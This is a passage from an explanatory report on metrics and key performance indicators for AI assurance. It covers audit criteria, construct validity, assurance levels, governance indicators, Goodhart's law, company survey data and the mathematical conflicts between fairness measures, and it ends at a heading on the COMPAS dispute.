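# Metrics and key performance indicators for internal and external assurance of AI systems

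## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and what are metrics for?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence so that someone can rely on a claim about an AI system or its maker, such as a bank's claim to customers that its lending model is fair. The people who have to rely on such a claim can seldom check it themselves, so they depend on other people's measurements and on someone's judgment of whether those measurements support the claim. Assurance is internal when the people doing it belong to the organization that builds or uses the system, and external when they come from outside, regardless of who pays them. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the UK government expects developers, deployers and specialist firms all to do some assurance, but it gives outside firms a particular role in verification, partly because the public cares as much about who does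 the assurance as about how they do it.

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* stays close to that origin, describing assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) proposes a more demanding definition, in which assurance is a process that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. This makes a good result part of the definition, so a careful examination that found a lending model unfair would hardly count as assurance. The accountants' sense is more useful because it is based on evidence and leaves the verdict open.

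### Assurance and audit

An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, several of whom work at the auditing firm BABL AI, describe audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which a system must meet to comply with a law or standard. Each condition must be definite enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. The reported conclusion distinguishes an audit from an impact assessment, which may produce only a ranked list of risks.

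Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audit from assurance more sharply. In business, they write, an auditor checks whether a company's statements and records match the activities they represent, while assurance also covers the processes that produced the records. They apply the same distinction to AI. In their view, audits concentrate on a system's outcomes, mostly happen after deployment, and look for what is wrong and which rule the system breaks. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with the staff to fix problems. They still regard audits as a major element of assurance.

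Usage in the field is looser than this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers call an evaluation an "audit" even when it runs alongside development or covers the whole organization, and Lam and colleagues use both "assurance" and "audit" in their title. The main difference is that an audit is retrospective and tied to compliance, while assurance is ongoing and often voluntary. This difference matters less to a reader than whether the examiners stated their criteria beforehand and reached a conclusion.

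### From a count to an indicator

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans, and in one month the model approves 1,800 applications from women. That raw count is nearly useless alone because it leaves out how many women applied. If 4,000 did, their approval rate was 45%. Suppose the model also approved 3,000 of 6,000 men, or 50%. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group, so the ratio for women is 45 divided by 50, or 0.90. The approval rates and the ratio are metrics, which are quantities calculated by a fixed rule from observations of a system or an organization. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same records should get the same number.

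The ratio becomes a key performance indicator (KPI) when the bank decides to manage by it and gives it a target and an owner. The target might be a ratio of at least 0.85 every quarter, and the owner might be the head of consumer lending, who is accountable for a miss. The bank's risk team may watch the same ratio, calculated the same way, for early signs of trouble. A fall from 0.90 to 0.86 within a month would still meet the target, but it could be the first sign of a broken data feed or a change in who is applying. Used this way, the ratio is a key risk indicator (KRI), a metric that people watch because a change in it can signal rising risk.

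Approval rates and impact ratios are outcome metrics, which describe what the system does. Process metrics, such as the share of model changes that a reviewer signed off before release or the number of days the bank takes to answer a complaint, describe what the organization does. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests that organizations report the rate and severity of software bugs, which are outcome metrics, together with the time they take to respond and make repairs, which is a process metric.

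Process metrics and outcome metrics cannot replace each other. A bank could review every model change on schedule and still refuse good applicants, and a model could maintain a healthy ratio for a year without anyone monitoring it. Kim and colleagues' rubric therefore grades process and outcome separately at each stage of a system's life, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. They acknowledge that they have not shown that good process causes good outcomes. They treat this as a widely accepted premise, since testing it would need long studies across many fields.

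### From a claim to a conclusion

Nobody can test "the system is fair" as it stands. Somebody has to turn the claim into a property, choose a metric for the property, run a test, compare the result with a target and state a conclusion. For the bank, the chain might look like this:

| Link | In the lending example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our lending model is fair" | It is so vague that no evidence could count against it |
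| Property | Women who would repay are as likely to get a loan as men who would | Customers had another kind of fairness in mind |
| Metric | The impact ratio | The ratio takes no account of who would repay |
| Test | The ratio over last quarter's decisions | The records omit people who gave up halfway through the form |
| Target | At least 0.85 | The bank picked a figure it already met |
| Conclusion | "The model met its target" | Readers take this to mean "the model is fair" |

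Even flawless work later in the chain does not correct an earlier mistake. If the metric is wrong for the property, an auditor can recalculate it precisely and find no error.

Researchers have studied the step from property to metric most closely. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the vocabulary of the quantitative social sciences to this step. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or a person's risk of reoffending. People infer it from things they can observe, and the inference always rests on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is named after.

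Jacobs and Wallach's most telling case comes from American healthcare, and relies on an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues. Some health systems use models to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Patient records don't record need directly, so many of these models predicted the future cost of a patient's care instead. But two equally sick people have different costs if one has trouble getting to see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. The model could have produced these results even if it was excellent at predicting cost.

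Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which work as a list of ways to catch this kind of mismatch:

- Face validity is whether the numbers look plausible. Predicted costs probably would.
- Content validity is whether the metric captures the whole property and nothing else. Cost fails here, since it mixes health with access to care.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property that have already proved sound.
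- Discriminant validity is freedom from some other property that has crept in, as race had through unequal access.
- Predictive validity is whether the metric goes along with relevant facts outside its own formula, such as how ill the patients were.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the numbers support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the property.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the numbers.

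The convergent check can mislead when the tools being compared share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrest records, and that this agreement would hide the problem. An assurance team that compares two vendors' products could likewise miss a flaw that both share.

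Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for, so none of these checks gives a simple pass or fail. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other systems' output, also treats validity as dependent on context. A metric that works well for mortgages needs a new argument for its validity before anyone uses it for credit cards. Fairness is even harder to measure because people disagree about what it means, which leads to competing formulas.

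The test itself can go wrong even with a sensible metric. A measurement is the true value plus an error, which Jacobs and Wallach write, for a person's height, as

ĥ = h + ε

where h is the true height, ĥ the measured one and ε the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, averaging many measurements removes them. If they lean one way, more data only makes the wrong answer more precise. On dating websites, for instance, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so no number of profiles will give the right average.

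Other failures are failures of reliability, which requires a measurement to stay the same when the thing measured has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that infers teaching quality from pupils' test results. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up each claimant's wages over a rolling month. A person paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Monthly income was a reasonable thing to measure, but the period over which the system counted wages made the measurement unreliable.

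Targets also cause problems because people change their behavior to meet them. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts used the teaching scores to decide who kept their jobs, schools manipulated their scores and teachers had reason to teach to the test. Any KPI tied to a bonus or penalty encourages the same response, so a metric that was fairly valid when the bank adopted it may be less valid two years later.

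### Limited and reasonable assurance

The last link, the conclusion, can be stronger or weaker, and accountants have exact terms for this. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, defines them in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in reported information. The practitioner always risks endorsing information that is materially wrong, which the IAASB calls engagement risk.

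In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the bank has calculated its impact ratio in accordance with the criteria". In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion in a negative form, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the ratio is materially misstated. For the bank, reasonable assurance might involve rebuilding the ratio from a sample of loan files and testing the controls on the data, while limited assurance might involve interviews and a check that the figures are consistent with each other. The definitions give no percentage for either level, and practitioners use professional judgment to decide what is "acceptably low".

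Both conclusions concern misstatement, which the IAASB defines as a difference between the reported information and a proper measurement under the criteria. If the criteria specify the impact ratio, even reasonable assurance establishes only that the reported ratio is correct. It does not establish whether the ratio was a good measure of fairness, unless the criteria include that question.

Assurance engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, another party, often the company, produces the figure and the practitioner checks it. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. Lam and colleagues prefer that AI auditors check measurements made by others, because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge their own work impartially, but they concede that direct testing may be a better guard against rubber-stamping.

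### Where the duty to measure comes from

AI assurance took its criteria, levels of confidence and idea of an independent conclusion from financial auditing, and its testing from engineering. Batarseh and colleagues trace the testing to the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, when developers of expert systems (programs that reason from coded knowledge) and military simulations worked out methods of verification and validation. Verification checks that the product of a development phase meets the conditions set at the start of that phase, and validation checks that the system satisfies its specified requirements. AI assurance also draws on safety engineering, which identifies how a machine or plant could fail before it does. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that safety engineering frameworks can be used for AI risk management.

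Two documents turned these habits into expectations for organizations that use AI. NIST released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023. It groups the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, described in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organization should choose metrics for its most significant risks first, record any risk it will not or cannot measure, and regularly review whether its metrics are still appropriate. People who did not build the system take part in these reviews, but they may be colleagues of the developers, so a company can follow the framework without involving outsiders. The organization should also evaluate bias and document the results, but NIST does not specify a fairness metric or threshold.

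NIST explains that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to remove from the framework any references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, which keeps the four functions but is called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

The other document is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. Clause 9.1 covers monitoring and measurement. According to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, an organization must determine what to measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to take measurements and analyze them. The organization chooses what to monitor and measure, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains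 in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, so two banks with similar lending models could both satisfy the clause while tracking different numbers. The standard also calls for an internal audit program.

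## Which indicators do companies track to manage AI ethics and risk?

Since ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework leave the choice of metrics to each organization, companies have to put together their own set. Most of the candidates are process metrics. They describe how well an organization keeps track of its AI systems, checks them and responds when something goes wrong, so they apply to a lending model and a customer-service chatbot alike. (Developers of the most capable models also track safety indicators, such as how often attacks on a model succeed.) Seven indicators cover most of the ground:

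| Indicator | Formula | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory completeness | AI systems in the register ÷ AI systems in use | Whether the organization knows what it is running | Whether anyone manages the listed systems well |
| Current impact assessments | Systems with an up-to-date assessment ÷ systems that need one | Whether someone has considered a system's effects on people | Whether the assessment was any good, or changed anything |
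| Overdue reviews | Unfinished reviews past their due date ÷ reviews due by today | Whether checking keeps pace with the number of systems | What the late reviews would have found |
| Time to fix | Median days from recording a finding to confirming the fix | How long known problems last | Problems that nobody recorded |
| Incident or complaint rate | Incidents or complaints ÷ uses of the system, × 10,000 | Harm that people noticed and reported | Harm that went unnoticed or unreported |
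| Override rate | Recommendations that reviewers changed ÷ recommendations they reviewed | How often people disagree with the system | Who was right |
| Training completion | Staff who finished the course ÷ staff who should take it | Whether the training reached people | Whether they learned anything or now act differently |

Gaps in the register, missing assessments, overdue reviews and untrained staff can all be signs of trouble before anyone is harmed. They are weak signs, since many late reviews would have found nothing. Incidents and complaints mostly record harm that has already happened, although a run of small complaints sometimes precedes a large failure. Overrides and time to fix fall between these two groups. A sudden jump in overrides may be the earliest sign that a model has gone wrong, and a long time to fix means that people stayed exposed to a problem the company knew about.

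Training figures often include only the total number of people trained. Microsoft gave responsible AI training to nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers over the past year, according to SecurityBrief US. Calculating a completion rate would also require the number of people who should have had the training, which is harder to estimate because the total combines staff and customers.

Companies that use AI agents, which take actions such as changing records or sending messages, need extra indicators. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) proposes seven KPIs for hospitals. One is the median time to cancel an agent's credentials after the hospital retires it or changes its job, because a retired agent with a working login can still reach patient records. Another is the number of "orphan" agents, which run without an active owner or approval. *Who Governs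 the Machine?* (2026) sets a target of zero AI identities (the accounts AI systems use to log in) without a designated owner. *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, from the practitioner site IF4IT, suggests the number of high-authority agents with overdue access reviews as a key risk indicator.

### Inventories and denominators

Suppose the bank from the lending example has 120 AI systems in its register and has assessed the impact of 114 of them, so it reports 95% coverage. Then someone finds 30 more systems in the purchasing records that nobody had listed or assessed. Coverage falls to 114 out of 150, or 76%, although the bank's work is no worse than before. The register was only 80% complete (120 out of 150), but the bank could not have calculated this before the search because it did not know the total number of systems. An incomplete register can distort any indicator that divides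 by the number of known systems.

A bank that cannot search everywhere can still estimate how many AI systems are missing from its register, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an independent check of one set of records finds 50 AI systems, 40 of which are already in the register. If those 50 are typical, the register holds about 80% of all systems, so a register of 120 systems implies a total of about 150 (120 ÷ 0.8). This estimate is too low if systems missing from the register also tend to be missing from the other records, as free tools that employees sign up for themselves might be.

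Government auditors have found AI systems missing from an agency's inventory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active uses in June 2025. By reading documents and interviewing officials, the auditors identified several AI tools for building criminal cases that were not listed. Other tools were listed late. For example, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025.

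Some of the growth therefore came from the IRS catching up on past reporting, and some of the change came from different reporting rules. Federal guidance told agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an inventory could grow or shrink even if the systems in use stayed the same. Other agencies have had reporting problems too. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The Small Business Administration published none of the inventories that the law required from 2021 through 2024, as MeriTalk reports in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

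Companies can also raise the share of systems assessed by classifying some as lower risk, which removes them from the denominator. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organizations said they were using or had used. The organizations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. They rated most of their systems "minimal risk". The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that organizations rate their own systems and have an incentive to choose the category with the fewest requirements. If a bank must assess only high-risk systems and has assessed 20 out of 30, its score is 67%. Moving eight of the unassessed systems into a lower category raises the score to 91% (20 out of 22) without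 any new assessments.

The definition of "assessed" also needs a time limit. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Google, argues that risk assessment should be continuous, not a single event. A company can build this into the formula by counting an assessment only if it is less than a year old and the model, its data and its purpose have had no major changes since. If 30 of the bank's 114 assessments fail that test, its figure falls from 76% to 56%.

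### Time to fix, incidents and overrides

A median time to fix usually covers only the findings that the company has closed, which leaves out those taking the longest to fix. If a bank has closed four findings in 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, and five others have been open for 90 days or more, the median is 7 days for the closed findings but at least 90 days for all nine. Reporting the age of open findings beside the median makes these delays visible.

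Incident figures need a denominator too. If the bank had 10 incidents in 20,000 lending decisions last year and 15 in 60,000 this year, the count rose by half while the rate fell from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 decisions. Public counts of AI incidents have no denominator. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report, gives figures from two of them. The AI Incident Database, whose editors check each submission by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, automatically scans news in many languages and recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. The totals depend heavily on the search method, and neither can be used to judge whether AI has become more dangerous per use.

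The override rate is probably the hardest of the seven to interpret. Suppose loan officers review 1,000 model recommendations and change 20, a rate of 2%. The model might be excellent, or the officers might be clicking "approve" without reading. To find out, the bank can ask experienced officers to decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the model's recommendations. If their decisions indicate that 8% of the recommendations were wrong, then about 80 of the 1,000 were wrong and the reviewers corrected at most 20. A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The model may be poor, the officers may distrust it, or the bank may be sending them only the difficult cases.

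### The Tech KPI Working Group's guidance

The Tech KPI Working Group's *Developing Key Performance Indicators for Human Rights Programs in the Technology Sector* (2026), produced by thirteen technology companies with help from the law firm Steptoe, addresses how to choose good indicators. The companies have an interest in which indicators are chosen because investors and regulators increasingly judge them by such figures. The companies hope regulators will use the guidance.

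The group separates thorough implementation from effectiveness, and thinks companies, regulators and campaigners often confuse the two. It calls thorough implementation "robustness", which is unrelated to a model's technical robustness. For example, training a quarter of the workforce on a policy is evidence of effort, but a company needs a separate measure of effectiveness to show whether those employees understand the policy.

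To build a KPI, a company picks an important part of its program, states its goal, and breaks that goal into steps with a definition of success for each. The goal is the KPI, and it can be something other than a number, such as an annual review of the human rights policy. A company that completes only some of the steps partially meets the KPI, but it can decide that one step is so important that missing it means failure.

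The group listed 13 major human rights risks in the technology sector and 76 ways in which companies can affect those rights, for better or worse. It then wrote sample KPIs for six of them. Each combines several steps, and these are the main numerical thresholds:

| Risk | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Governments use a company's products to track vulnerable people | Over 90% of the people identified for training receive it, and trainees answer over 90% of test questions correctly |
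| Governments make overbroad demands for user data | The company reviews all demands and escalates over 95% of those that its rules say to escalate |
| Customers use products to collect biometric data without consent | Monitoring plans cover over 75% of government contracts, and controls cover over 90% of bulk and direct sales |
| AI discriminates | The company reduces identified risks in at least 90% of data sources, uses none that exceed its risk limit, and deals with at least 90% of the risks found in testing within, for example, six months |
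| Products enable child trafficking | There are no overt cases, and the company investigates every risk it identifies |
| Factories and data centers use local water and power | Residents lose less than 15% of their access, and the company corrects every negative audit finding within six months |

The thresholds are examples that companies can adjust, and the group does not report testing them. Those for AI discrimination cover only how the company handles data and test results, not how the system treats people. The water and power KPI does include a limit on what residents lose. The group says that effects on water and power can generally be measured objectively, and that it chose a program-level goal for AI because AI development and oversight are still young.

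The group's warnings are at least as useful as its sample KPIs. Too many KPIs dilute each other, so a company might keep one for each main part of its program. KPIs should use objective data where possible. The group advises against using the number of incidents as an overall KPI, because a rogue employee or an outside event can cause an incident even at a company with strong controls. It still wants companies to track incidents and learn from them, especially from how people got around the controls. A company that measures a weakness should fix it, since others can use an ignored finding against the company.

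The trafficking KPI sets a target of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the advice about incidents. The group justifies this target by the severity of the crime. But a company that looks less hard for trafficking will find it easier to report no cases and to investigate every risk it has identified.

### Goodhart's law

That difficulty is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. At first the number and the thing it stands for tend to move together, because nobody has a reason to change one without the other. A target gives people a reason to change the number, which is usually easier than changing what it measures. The schools that manipulated their teaching scores were responding to this kind of incentive.

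Suppose the bank tells a team to close 90% of its findings within 30 days. In the first quarter, the team records 40 findings and closes 30 of them on time, or 75%. In the next quarter, it meets 40 similar problems but leaves the ten hardest out of the log and closes the other 30 on time. Its score rises to 100%, and managers cannot see the ten missing problems. The team could also raise its score without lying outright by splitting one easy finding into five, or by closing a hard one with a note that management "accepts the risk".

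Targets for low incident counts are worse, because the people who report incidents are often the people evaluated against the target. The Tech KPI Working Group asks how likely an employee is to raise a problem if doing so lowers her own pay and that of her colleagues and bosses. Suppose the bank's 15 incidents in 60,000 decisions become 36 after it opens a confidential reporting line. The rate has risen from 2.5 to 6 per 10,000, though the lending model may not have changed. If bonuses depended on a low rate, the managers who opened the line would earn less. Workplace accidents are also underreported. Many in the Netherlands never reach the Labour Authority, according to a notice on the Netherlands Court of Audit's *ICT and open data* page.

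One remedy is to pair each target with a second indicator that gets worse if people cheat on the first. The working group's training KPI does this by combining delivery with test results, so that a company gains little by rushing everyone through a course that nobody follows. The same idea works for other indicators:

- For findings closed on time, the company also watches how many findings each team records and how many it has to reopen.
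- For reported incidents, it watches what share staff reported before a customer or regulator did.
- For completed impact assessments, it watches how many unlisted systems turn up in each search.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* requires a hospital to meet a higher maturity level's thresholds on all seven KPIs at the same time before it reaches that level, so a good score on one KPI cannot make up for a bad score on another.

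Pairing indicators makes cheating harder, but still possible. A company can let trainees retake a multiple-choice test until they pass. Even without cheating, the score measures what people remember at the end of a course, which may differ from what they do six months later. It therefore also makes sense not to tie pay to incident counts, as the working group's warning implies, and to use the counts for learning and for checking whether the reporting channels work. Someone outside the team, often internal audit, can also recount the figures from the original records.

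### How common is this kind of measurement?

Surveys of company practice give very different impressions, partly because they ask different people different questions. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and scored their answers with its own model of "responsible AI" maturity. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports an average score of 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 4. A company at level 1 has developed basic practices, at level 2 is integrating them, at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 has comprehensive and fully operational practices. According to McKinsey, the average company was still integrating practices such as defined key risk indicators.

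McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the average rose to 2.3 in the next round, which covered about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. The two averages are only roughly comparable because McKinsey added a dimension for AI agents to its model between rounds. Only about a third of the organizations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents. Those with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6, against 1.8 for those without one. This is consistent with using ownership as an indicator, although well-run companies may simply be more likely both to assign an owner and to score well.

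All of these scores come from what people said about their own employers. Most of the people in the second round were poorly placed to be neutral, because respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey also has an interest, since it sells companies advice on AI and presents spending on responsible AI as a source of profit.

The latest AI Index takes its figures on company practice from the same survey, which Stanford ran with McKinsey, so it is not an independent check. The index is, by its own description, an independent initiative, and a summary on the site jc-aiwiki lists Google and OpenAI among its supporters. The survey had no responses from China. Its most encouraging result, reported by Stanford HAI, is that the share of organizations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. That figure comes from a question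 about the effects of such policies, where one possible answer was "have not implemented RAI policies." The other 89% may have anything from a full program to a page of principles. Among respondents, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their decisions, and 33% cited NIST's framework.

Only 8% of the roughly 500 organizations (about 40) reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the group is so small that a few companies could account for much of the increase. The survey results also don't show whether companies that reported no incidents had none or had no way to notice them.

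Public documents suggest a much lower level of practice. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the 2025 results of their AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 2,972 companies. A language model read the companies' reports, policies and websites, and filled in an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries. These were among the results:

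| Practice | Share of companies reporting it |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Any AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

The companies described strategies and committees much more often than the records needed to calculate indicators. A company without a register of its AI systems, for example, cannot reliably calculate what share of them have had impact assessments. However, many companies may keep registers that they do not mention in public documents. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also have an interest in more disclosure. Their questionnaire builds on UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics, and ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management support the project, partly to get data they can compare across companies.

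The report puts the share of companies that follow a recognized AI governance framework at 28.7% on one page and 13% in the summary, perhaps because the two figures use different denominators. The lower figure fits the accompanying text, which says that nearly nine in ten companies make no such commitment.

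## Why do measures of fairness disagree?

Process indicators can show that a company reviewed its hiring tool on schedule, but not how the tool treats applicants. Finding that out requires comparing the tool's results between groups. There are several reasonable ways to make this comparison, and they often lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. Much of this disagreement is mathematical, so better data would not always resolve it.

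### What each measure counts

Suppose an employer uses a tool to decide which applicants to interview. Each applicant either would or would not do the job well, and the tool either selects or rejects them, so there are four possible results:

| | Would do the job well | Would not do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Rejected | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

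The common fairness measures are rates built from these counts. An auditor calculates a rate for each group separately and checks whether the results are equal, or nearly so:

| Measure | Formula | Idea behind making it equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | Groups should share opportunities in proportion to who applies |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Suitable people should have the same chance whatever their group |
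| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | People without the predicted trait should face the same odds of a wrong "yes" |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | A "yes" should mean the same thing in every group |
| Calibration | Among people with a given score, the share who have the trait | Every score should mean the same thing in every group |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equal PPV "predictive parity" and equality of both error rates "error rate balance". Calibration is similar to predictive parity, but it applies at every score, while PPV averages over everyone above the cutoff. A calibrated tool can still have unequal PPVs if the people it selects from one group mostly have very high scores and those it selects from the other group mostly score just above the cutoff.

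The selection rate has the longest history in law. It is the basis of the impact ratio, to which the four-fifths rule applies. The rule comes from US employment guidelines that date from 1978. Under the current version from the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that combats job discrimination, enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact". This evidence is not conclusive, because the employer can respond by showing that the procedure predicts job performance. The agencies also usually look at the whole hiring process first, so an AI screening tool with a poor ratio may escape attention if later interviews even out the result.

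The legal idea behind the rule is disparate impact. As the National Law Review explains, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of their group.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind them, effective January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Employers still have reason to calculate the impact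 ratio, because liability for disparate impact would remain without the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. New York City's bias audit law also uses this ratio.

### One tool, four tests

Suppose the employer's tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The base rate, meaning the share who would do the job well, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups the tool has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%.

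| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Suitable but rejected (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable but selected (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (TN) | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool passes the tests of equal PPV and equal false negative rates. It fails the test of equal false positive rates, because an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. It also fails the four-fifths rule badly, with an impact ratio of 0.4 (20 ÷ 50). An employer who reported the two passes and a campaigner who reported the two failures would both be telling the truth.

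Improving one measure worsens another. If the employer lowers the cutoff for group B until that group's false positive rate is also 20%, the tool selects 160 unsuitable people along with the 160 suitable ones. Its PPV for group B falls to 50%, and the impact ratio is still only 0.64. To reach 0.8 while selecting 500 people from group A, the employer would have to select 400 from group B, which has only 200 suitable applicants. The employer could instead cut group A's selections to 250, but at the same PPV it would then turn away 300 of that group's 500 suitable applicants. Using a different cutoff for each group can also be illegal, because US employers may not use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex.

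### Why no tool can pass every test

Chouldechova derived the relationship behind these numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people with the trait, and the tool catches all of them except the false negatives:

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

PPV fixes how many false positives come with each true positive. If the PPV is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general:

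FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the trait. Substituting the first two lines, N cancels out:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. So when base rates are unequal, a tool that selects some people with the trait and some without it cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. Retraining cannot change this unless it eliminates all false positives.

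In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that among people who score 0.7, about 70% have the trait. Second, people who have the trait must get the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must be true of people who do not have it. Without calibration, someone using the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The other two conditions protect people who will behave alike from getting systematically different scores.

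The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Write y for the average score of people with the trait and x for that of people without it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If suitable people average 0.8 in both groups, then unsuitable people must average 0.2 in the group with a 50% base rate and 0.05 in the group with a 20% base rate. The same x and y can satisfy the equation for two different base rates only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. So a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, a tool could meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless for choosing anyone. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with human judges would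 not avoid the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

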